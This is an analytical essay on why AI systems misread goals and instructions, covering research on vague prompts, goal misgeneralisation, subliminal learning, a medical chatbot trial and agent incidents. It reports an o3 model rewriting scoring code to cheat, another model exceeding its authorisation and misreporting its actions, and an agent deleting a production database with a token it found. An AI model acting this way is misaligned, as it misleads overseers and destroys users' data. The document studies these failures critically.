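If machines use the wrong cues, developers can try to teach them the ones people use. Training on the repainted pictures was an indirect way of trying this. The network that learned only from them coped better with most kinds of distortion, though not with blurring. But texture is useful evidence, and by ignoring it the network lost accuracy on ordinary photographs, where its first guess was right only 60 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both kinds of picture and finished with ordinary ones, it did slightly better than the original on photographs, and its score for locating objects in a different collection rose from 70.7 to 75.1.

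*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes a more direct approach, training vision models towards people's judgements of similarity. Researchers often collect these judgements by showing people, for example, a cat, a dog and a lorry and asking which is the odd one out. If people pick the lorry, training can bring the model's internal states for the cat and the dog closer together.

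This should help when a model groups things by a cue that people would ignore, but it can correct only the differences that show up in the comparisons. If none of the pictures has a copyright tag, people's answers can't correct the model's use of tags. Human judgement also wouldn't have fixed the pneumonia data. A doctor's knowledge of asthma did reveal the problem, but only because she could read the rule.

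### From the laboratory to use

These experiments show what could go wrong better than they show how often it will. To make an adversarial example, someone has to choose thousands of tiny changes in the right directions, and the arithmetic above shows why random noise rarely has the same effect. The results are therefore a warning to anyone whose system people try to fool, such as a spam filter, but they don't measure how often driving systems misclassify things on ordinary roads.

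Subliminal learning happens during training, so the risk is to a company that trains its model on the output of a related one, not to a doctor who reads a list of numbers from a chatbot or pastes one into it. Checking the text for suspicious content is not enough to protect the company, and the same text may be harmless under one training method but not another. Feng and colleagues note that most studies, including theirs, have used simple preferences, and that nobody yet knows which more complex behaviours can spread this way.

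A shortcut such as the tag works only if the cue still goes with the right answer where people use the machine. A hospital considering a diagnostic model could test it on patients from another hospital, whose notes have different templates and abbreviations. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the model had relied on those features of the notes. But if both hospitals quickly treat women with suspected preeclampsia, few of these women may come to harm. A model trained to predict harm could then be accurate at both hospitals and still rate the women as safe to send home.

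## Experiments on how machines read instructions

Unlike the image classifiers and risk models in those experiments, an agent receives instructions, and it can go wrong for three reasons. Suppose a doctor tells an agent connected to the hospital's records to archive her patient's old scan. If the patient has three old scans, the instruction is incomplete. If the patient has only one, but training has tied "old" to whatever comes last in a list, the agent misreads the instruction. Or the agent may be able to tell which scan the doctor means and archive all of them anyway, because training rewarded it for clearing files. The log of a wrong action could look the same in each case, so experimenters have to set up situations that separate the causes.

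### Requests that leave something out

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating it. If a doctor says that a scan is too blurred to read, a colleague will infer that she wants another. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that language models could likewise infer requirements missing from the prompt, and did so 41.1 per cent of the time. But incomplete prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Writing out every requirement didn't reliably help either, because models have trouble following long lists and some requirements conflict.

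In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their questions to a research agent, which searches for documents and writes a report with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent. In 176 of 203 cases, the researcher's final question contained information that the first one lacked, most often the scope, such as a period or a population. The team then removed details like these from benchmark questions and gave the vaguer questions to three agents. For example, a question about NSAIDs and COX-2 inhibitors became one about "pain relievers" and "enzyme inhibitors".

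The agents' answers covered less of the original questions, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A well-sourced answer to the wrong question is harder to notice than an invented reference. The agents' searches also contained more words found in neither the question nor anything they had retrieved, so the agents were probably filling the gaps from their training.

The agents were scored against the complete question, which they never saw. This was hard on them, because a broad answer to a broad question isn't a mistake. It is more worrying that all three agents most often gave no sign of detecting that anything was missing. When they did detect a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking about it. Stating an assumption didn't seem to help, since those answers mostly lost more quality than the others. This may be because the gaps that agents detect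 tend to be the serious ones.

Guessing can do more damage when an agent changes things. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worded each of 69 routine tasks in operating software, such as deleting out-of-date files, in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named its target and how much harm a mistake could do. The files and the correct action were the same for every wording of a task, and the agents could act without asking for approval.

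Vague targets caused most of the trouble. When an instruction named its target exactly, the agents did the right thing and nothing more 68 per cent of the time. When it said something like "the old one" and several things fitted, they did so only 9 per cent of the time. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the figure from 51 to 29 per cent. Ji and colleagues think agents can recover from weak wording if it could apply to only one thing. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that leaving out a user's preferences, such as the format of the answer, usually did little harm.

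Across all the wordings, agents touched the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. The abstract gives a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

### When to ask

Whether an agent should ask depends on the stakes as well as on how unsure it is. Let p be the chance that its best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of bothering the user. Asking is worthwhile when

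(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the agent has a 95 per cent chance of being right and a question takes one minute of the user's time. If a wrong guess takes ten minutes to fix, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so the agent should go ahead. If it takes 1,000 minutes, guessing wastes 50 minutes on average, and the agent should ask.

The agents tested by Ji and colleagues responded to uncertainty but hardly at all to stakes. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0 per cent when it described a shared or live one. The researchers suggest that a vague target leaves an obvious question about which one is meant, while danger alone doesn't point to any missing fact.

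How often an agent asks questions also depends on its harness, the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32 per cent of runs with OpenAI's own harness but in only 11 per cent with another, where it tended to stop after describing a plan. DeepSeek-v4 asked in less than 2 per cent of runs with the second harness, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38 per cent.

Models do better on unclear tasks when they ask questions and get answers. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 reports of software problems and gave the full versions to a second model, which played the user. The coding models hardly ever asked anything unless the prompt told them to. Making questions compulsory improved results by up to 74 per cent compared with working from the short report alone. Real users would probably help less, since the simulated user answered every question from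 a complete description and knew which files needed changing.

How much asking questions helps an agent depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents received the information they asked for, they would complete 15.4 percentage points more of the tasks with unclear goals, but only 1.2 points more of those with missing constraints. They would also break fewer constraints, but a completion score doesn't measure this, because an agent can finish a task while breaking a rule that nobody mentioned.

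An agent that asked about everything would never miss a gap in its instructions, but people would soon stop using it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions can waste effort without improving the result. Developers therefore have to train agents to judge when a question is needed. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. When the test also included complete instructions, the agent correctly decided whether to ask 84 per cent of the time. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask.

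Machines look somewhat better in everyday use than in the experiments. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that during complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. But people rarely interrupt it, so the comparison doesn't show that it asks whenever it should.

### The coin at the end of the level

A complete instruction can also fail because training has given the system a different goal. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level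 during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but does not pursue the intended goal.

More training of the same kind could not have prevented this. Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, every sequence of moves τ that earns one also earns the other:

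R(τ) = R′(τ)

Each training step changes the network's weights w by an amount that depends on the moves it made and the reward it received:

new w = old w + change(τ, R(τ))

If we replace R with R′, every number in this calculation stays the same. With the same starting weights and the same random choices, an agent rewarded for getting the coin and an agent rewarded for going right would become identical networks. So the rewards cannot favour one goal over the other, however many levels there are.

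When two goals fit the training levels equally well, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are easier for the network to learn, and going right seems to be easier than finding a coin. Designers can influence the outcome by including levels where the two goals differ. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

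A test score can hide this kind of misreading. In *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, the agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels. A program that only cycled between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right got it 55.5 per cent of the time by running into it, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had even partly learned what the coin was for.

Even "go right" is a guess about what the agent had learned, since "go to the wall at the end" fits the training levels too. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. However, the part of its network that estimates how well the game is going gave its highest values at the wall. That part had learned a different goal from the part that chooses moves, and neither had learned to pursue the coin.

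Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether this agent has a goal at all. It passes if its moves are more probable assuming it is pursuing some goal than assuming it is following a fixed set of responses. A goal in this sense is a pattern in behaviour, and doesn't require the network to want anything. They could do the calculation only in a very small grid world, where it correctly distinguished an agent heading for the wrong place from one that had memorised a route.

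Sometimes there is no fact about which goal was right. In another game, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem. That is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, and the training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered. The coin is different because the designers wanted the agent to reach it, and the reward still depended on it. In ConceptARC, the agents' unintended rules sometimes fitted every example, so the examples couldn't show which rule was intended either.

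These experiments used small networks that played games and received no instructions in words. But the argument about identical rewards also applies to language models, and it supports the earlier worry that training on human ratings may select for what raters like instead of accuracy. Finding out whether a particular chatbot has learned the wrong goal requires testing it on cases where the accurate answer differs from the one raters like.

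### When the score rewards the wrong thing

The coin agent was rewarded for doing what its designers wanted, so it scored badly on the new levels when it failed to do that. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system scores well without doing what people wanted, because its score is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for their real one. In a well-known early example, designers wanted an agent to race in the boat game CoastRunners, but the game gave points for hitting targets, so the agent drove in circles to hit them. This agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

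METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, doesn't think that excuse applies to language models. It gave OpenAI's o3 programming and research tasks that a computer scored automatically. In some runs, o3 changed the scoring code or found the stored answer and submitted it, instead of solving the problem. This happened in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large collection of tasks, but in every run on one task from another collection. In the second collection, the model could see all the scoring code, which made the code easier to exploit and may also have given the model the idea.

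METR then asked o3 ten times whether one of these plans adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted. Those cases may be misreadings like the coin agent's, so METR's examples probably don't all have the same cause.

If o3 had misunderstood the task, clearer instructions should have helped. METR tested this on one task, running each version of the prompt 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to do this in 14 of 20 runs, though METR admits that the model could probably tell the story was artificial. People who attempted METR's tasks were offered money for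 high scores, and METR knows of only one who did anything similar, though people had other ways to cheat.

A year later, exploits had become common enough to make one model's ability very hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not how long a model can run. It is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on how it treated those attempts:

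| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the exploits as failures comes closest to what a user would get, since a user wants the work done and not just a high score. But a model that exploits the scoring code might have been able to do the task legitimately, so this figure, the lowest of the three, may underestimate its competence.

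METR now also says that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, which showed no effect on o3. But that result came from one task and a few prompts, and wording may matter more for other models or tasks.

### Staying within scope

Finishing a job can be a proxy objective, just as a test score can, and an agent trained to finish jobs may treat a limit on its authority as one more obstacle. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done.

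The press accounts give no rate for these failures. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the model "occasionally" went ahead without asking permission. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it could also use outside tools or services when this was unsafe. Yet it had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. This resembles the problem of when to ask, except that here the agent needs permission as well as information.

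Any of the three causes could explain why an agent goes ahead without permission, because it may not have been told the limits of its task. The UK's AI Security Institute has more specific results from tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then did it anyway. Its stated reasons included that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests it went ahead even though the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope.

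"Nobody forbade it" could be a misreading of an instruction that lists only what is allowed, but it is a poor excuse when the instruction rules out everything else. "It's harmless" is a reason to set the limit aside, not a reading of the instruction. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use, where agents have also deleted data and entered systems they were not supposed to touch.

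### Is this a failure of understanding?

METR thinks the models know what users want but seem "misaligned with the user's goals". Like most students who copy answers in an exam, o3 seems to have understood what the task was for and to have been unlikely to stop if it were explained again. It described its plan correctly and kept cheating when told not to. The tendency plausibly came from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever gets a high score, because exploits sometimes get high scores in training.

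The opposing argument is that a model can say the right thing about a request without being guided by it. When METR asked o3 about its plan, METR gave it a new task, judging a plan instead of making one. Models can do well at one and badly at the other. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and recognise that its own attempt didn't rhyme, and Claude described a method of addition that it hadn't used. The question may also have suggested its own answer, since people seldom ask whether a plan respects their intentions unless they suspect it doesn't. It would help to know how o3 answers the same question about its honest plans.

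On an ability account, understanding a request surely includes using it to decide what to do. If an assistant could repeat every instruction perfectly but never acted on any of them, his employer would eventually wonder whether he understood them. With o3, however, the difference between the score and the task affected its code as well as its answers to questions. One program it wrote took a shortcut when it detected the scoring software and was written to do the real calculation otherwise. That program is hard to explain unless o3 had some grasp of the difference while writing it.

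METR therefore seems to be right about its clearest cases, although "motivation" may imply too much. The word could mean a desire, or only a trained tendency that overrides what the model can tell about the user's wishes. Queloz and Beckmann's distinction between depth and hold describes the second possibility without settling whether models have desires. In their terms, the model's understanding of what the user wants may be deep enough, but it has too little hold on what the model does.

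Researchers could test this description much as they tested the taxi network, by finding an internal state that marks a plan as against the user's wishes and then strengthening that state. If the model then chose an honest solution without any new information about the task, it already had the understanding it needed. If the state appeared only when someone asked about the plan, the sceptics would have a better case.

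The answer also affects how the doctor can protect her records. She could ask the agent to state which scan it is about to archive and what it has permission to change. That would often expose an incomplete instruction or a misreading before the agent acts. It would not stop an agent that can state its limits correctly and then exceed them, so she would also need software that prevents it from changing the other scans.

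## Trials and surveys of people who use AI

The researchers who wrote vague instructions for those agents knew what they had left out. A person with a bad headache usually doesn't know which detail a doctor would want, so she may not mention it to a chatbot. She may also trust the reply too much or too little. Experimenters can measure both problems by giving people a task with a known answer and comparing their results using the model with the model's results alone.

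### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues, a team based mainly at Oxford, ran a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home, including gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best next step, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

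Participants imagined being the patient in medical scenarios, which included details irrelevant to the illness, so they had to work out what mattered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering), or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS's. Participants then chose a next step and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as right if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 answers.

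The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions that the models had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Chose the right next step, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

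People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48 per cent. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's rate at more than 40 per cent. The paper's abstract understates the difference by saying only that chatbot users were "no better" than the control group.

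The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of next step. About 43 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than those for choosing what to do next. The models alone chose the right next step only 56.3 per cent of the time on average, so people who copied their answers exactly would have gained about 13 percentage points. The models' scores for naming conditions may also be inflated, because a longer list is more likely to include a right answer and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. This doesn't affect the comparison between chatbot users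 and the control group, since both answered the same way.

### Where the right answer got lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations, down from 95 per cent when the models had the whole scenario. Many more right answers disappeared between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Even if every right answer came from the chatbot, the share of users who kept a relevant suggestion was at most about

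34.5 / 68.6 = 0.50

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of the suggestions were right, so it would be unfair to say that people ignored good advice. Of the conditions people listed in their answers, 38.7 per cent were right, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some people may have forgotten a suggestion by the time they answered, but many probably had no way to tell which one to believe.

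Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what people had failed to tell the models. In 16, the first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) gives this example and reports that about half the time, mistakes seemed to result from user error. But the 16 is a count of incomplete first messages, not mistakes, and patients often leave things out at first with doctors too. Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the reporter that the burden shouldn't necessarily fall on users.

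Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. The other had a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Only the first said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. GPT-4o was therefore responding partly to a difference in the facts, although Science News presents the case as a small change of wording with a large effect and the researchers call the messages very similar. GPT-4o could still have asked the second participant how the headache began, and a stiff neck with sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is an emergency too.

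The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In one conversation, a model expanded on the word "pre-eclampsia" in the user's message, although it wasn't central to the scenario. The doctor's diagnostic model could make the same mistake if a colleague had mentioned the disease in passing in the patient's notes. In another conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the participants were in Britain. Users sometimes recovered from errors; for example, one with the kidney-stone scenario steered Llama 3 away from a misreading and reached the right conclusion.

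Users also narrowed the conversation themselves by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" A doctor would probably answer that and then ask about something else. Missing a brain bleed could do so much harm that even a 1 per cent chance of one justifies asking when the headache started.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot that asks users for details before answering their health questions. In four studies with 163 people, participants valued these questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomised comparison, participants rated this chatbot more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. These ratings don't measure whether people made better decisions after answering the chatbot's questions.

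### Cheaper tests that missed the problem

Companies could test medical chatbots more easily without recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. They first gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams, matched to the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

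They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. Their choices of next step also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or none did. The scenarios they found hard were only a weak guide to which ones people would find hard, and no guide when the task was naming conditions.

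This is another reason to doubt the coding experiments with a simulated user, because a language model given the full facts may convey them much better than a person who has them. The trial's participants also had the full facts in writing, which most patients don't.

### Objections, and newer models

People may talk about made-up symptoms differently from their own, as Ethan Goh of Stanford pointed out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Goh was first author of the 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses. A real patient could say where it hurts without consulting a page of text, and would have a stronger reason to get the answer right than the £2.25 the researchers paid. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, and they have no clear written description of their symptoms to work from. These differences could have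 raised or lowered the scores. The control group worked in the same artificial setting, so the setting can't easily explain why chatbot users did worse at naming medical conditions, unless it affects conversation more than searching.

The researchers registered the design of the human trial in advance but added the tests of the models alone afterwards. They replaced 98 participants because technical failures stopped GPT-4o or Llama 3 from responding. Dropout rates were similar in all four groups. A later *Publisher Correction* changed only the labels on a graph.

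The more serious objection is that the models are old. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing the company's internal data, told CNA that current models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the trial. A GP who co-authored the trial replied in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

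Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, and reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it rated 51.6 per cent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam, because it forced the system to choose one of four options and stopped it from asking questions. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with both exam-style prompts and messages written as a patient might write them.

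The objection is fair, because a test that bars chatbots from asking questions can't show whether a newer one would have asked about the headache. But researchers also wrote the patient-style messages, so this comparison can't show what real people would leave out or which suggestions they would believe. In the Oxford trial, many of the right answers were lost after the model had given them, and improving the model's medical knowledge wouldn't by itself prevent that.

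Syfrah lists a trial, NCT07250516, that is closer to a repeat of the Oxford trial. It randomly assigns members of the public to DeepSeek or a search engine and compares their diagnoses with their first guesses. The Oxford trial didn't record first guesses, so it can't show how often a chatbot led someone to abandon a correct one.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who rely on a chatbot guess where it will be right. A person sees whether a model got one question right, then judges how likely it is to get a different question right. The researchers call the rule linking what the person saw to that judgement the "human generalisation function". They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task, and found that people generalise consistently enough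 for software to predict their judgements.

People often infer one ability from another, and with other people this often works. Someone who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly do long division, and a doctor who has passed her exams will probably think to ask when a headache began. A model can have one such ability without the other, which is why a correct definition was poor evidence that a model could use the concept.

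The study's most surprising result is that a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it, especially when mistakes are costly. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose there are 100 questions, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs L. The value of using a model is then

right answers − L × wrong answers

The smaller model often fails in obvious ways, so people use it only for 20 simple questions. The larger one impresses them, and they use it for 90.

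| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Would get right out of all 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Questions people use it for | 20 | 90 |
| Right answers | 19 | 76 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 14 |
| Value if a mistake costs 1 | 18 | 62 |
| Value if a mistake costs 10 | 9 | −64 |

The larger model is better as long as the penalty for a mistake is below about 4.4. Above that, its extra mistakes outweigh its extra right answers. If people used it only for the questions it reliably gets right, it would be better whatever the penalty. So the loss in this example comes from people's misplaced expectations, not from the model's extra ability. A safety driver who stops watching because the car has handled every junction so far makes a similar inference.

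GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors get more of these questions right. That helps only if people's trust doesn't grow faster than the models improve. The experiment also asked people to generalise between test questions, whereas regular users learn from experience where a chatbot tends to fail. They can learn this only where they eventually find out the right answer. A programmer finds out when code won't run, but someone who stays at home with what a chatbot called indigestion may never find out that it was gallstones if the pain later passes.

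### How sure the reader becomes

A chatbot could help by making clear which of its answers are doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the models' own confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. Confidence is well calibrated if, for instance, 80 per cent of the answers held with 80 per cent confidence are right. To measure how far it falls short, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

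error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 43 right, and another 50 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 27 right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.05. If readers are 95 per cent sure of the first group and 85 per cent sure of the second, their average gap is 0.20. Most of that comes from the second group, where readers didn't learn that the model's confidence was only 60 per cent.

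Those numbers are only an illustration, but the experiments found a gap in the same direction. On both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, the models' confidence was much closer to their accuracy than the readers' confidence was. The models were overconfident on multiple-choice questions too, but readers' poor calibration there came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

A model's confidence helps a reader sort good answers from bad only if it is higher when the model is right, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong 30 per cent. In the Oxford trial, participants' confidence in their own judgement of urgency tended to be higher when they were right, so they had some ability to tell when their judgement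 was correct.

Two users in the Oxford trial seemed to treat the chatbot as a person when they explained their choices, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Relying on a human adviser's confidence can be reasonable, because people who bluff often get caught. A fluent explanation is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, as slang was for the judges in the Turing tests.

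### What people say about machines

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The respondents split almost evenly on whether language models understand language. They were also often wrong when they predicted each other's answers. For example, they greatly overestimated how many colleagues thought that scaling up existing methods could solve real-world problems.

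The even split is good evidence that the field had no consensus, but some respondents may have disagreed only about what counts as understanding. Models have also changed so much since 2022 that the result can't be treated as current expert opinion.

If people told a pollster that a chatbot understands them, their statements would be even harder to interpret. They might mean that its answers are useful, that it grasps what they are trying to say, or that it feels something. A careful survey could ask about each of these separately. It would be the natural way to find out how many people believe that chatbots have experiences, which a trial of medical decisions doesn't measure. It could not establish whether those beliefs are true, or whether people act on them.

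Surveys show how widely people use these systems, but use and satisfaction are poor guides to benefit. In a 2024 survey, about one in six American adults said they consulted chatbots for health information at least once a month. After the Oxford trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. A survey of those users alone would have suggested that GPT-4o helped them. Because the researchers had assigned people at random and knew the right answers, they could see that the GPT-4o group was no better than the control group at choosing where to seek help, and worse at working out what was wrong.

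## Reports of software agents that acted on a wrong picture

When an agent damages a company's live systems, there is no control group like the one in the Oxford trial, and the only evidence is what the people involved kept and chose to publish. A good report can still show how the mistake developed by working out what each person and each machine believed at each step. A model counts here as believing a claim if its written reasoning and its actions treat the claim as true, though in some of these cases the two disagreed.

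### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When some login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

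At least three mistaken beliefs contributed to this. By its own later account, the agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane thought the token could only add and remove web domains, because he had created it for that, but it worked for everything in the account. He also thought he had usable backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups too, but according to Information Age, Crane didn't know this.

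Crane wanted a repair in staging, but the agent acted as if deleting storage were part of that repair. The token and the backups determined how much damage this mismatch did. With a narrower token, the agent's attempt might have ended in an error message, and with backups stored elsewhere, PocketOS might have been offline for only a few hours. If the agent had checked what it was deleting, neither of Crane's beliefs would have mattered that day.

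Crane then restored a three-month-old backup and wrote that all later reservations were gone, which also turned out to be wrong. A few days later, Abdelwahab wrote for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster copies offsite and that the customer had all its data back. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Crane also posted that Railway had recovered the recent data. The three-month loss reported in many accounts of the incident is therefore what Crane believed that weekend, although the disruption to his customers that Saturday was real.

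The two sides also disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one tied to a single project, but admits that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where someone can act, but Crane wanted one that also limited what they could do. A token for the production project might still have allowed the deletion.

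Accounts of the instruction also conflict. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody asked the agent to delete anything. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation says the developer gave it access to the production environment. Crane told his critics that he "didn't give it access, it found it". In practice, an agent that can read a powerful token has access, whatever the owner intended. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab quotes the original instruction, so readers can't tell how clearly it confined the work to staging. That is a serious omission, because in the experiments on routine computer tasks, naming the target exactly made a large difference to whether agents did the right thing.

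Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions made by the method the agent used, matching the delay already in place on its website. The delay protects customers whether an agent misunderstands its task, ignores a rule or guesses badly, so Railway didn't need to know which had happened.

### What the agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied, in what he calls a confession, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane doesn't include any of the agent's reasoning from before the deletion, so this reply is the only direct evidence of what the agent assumed.

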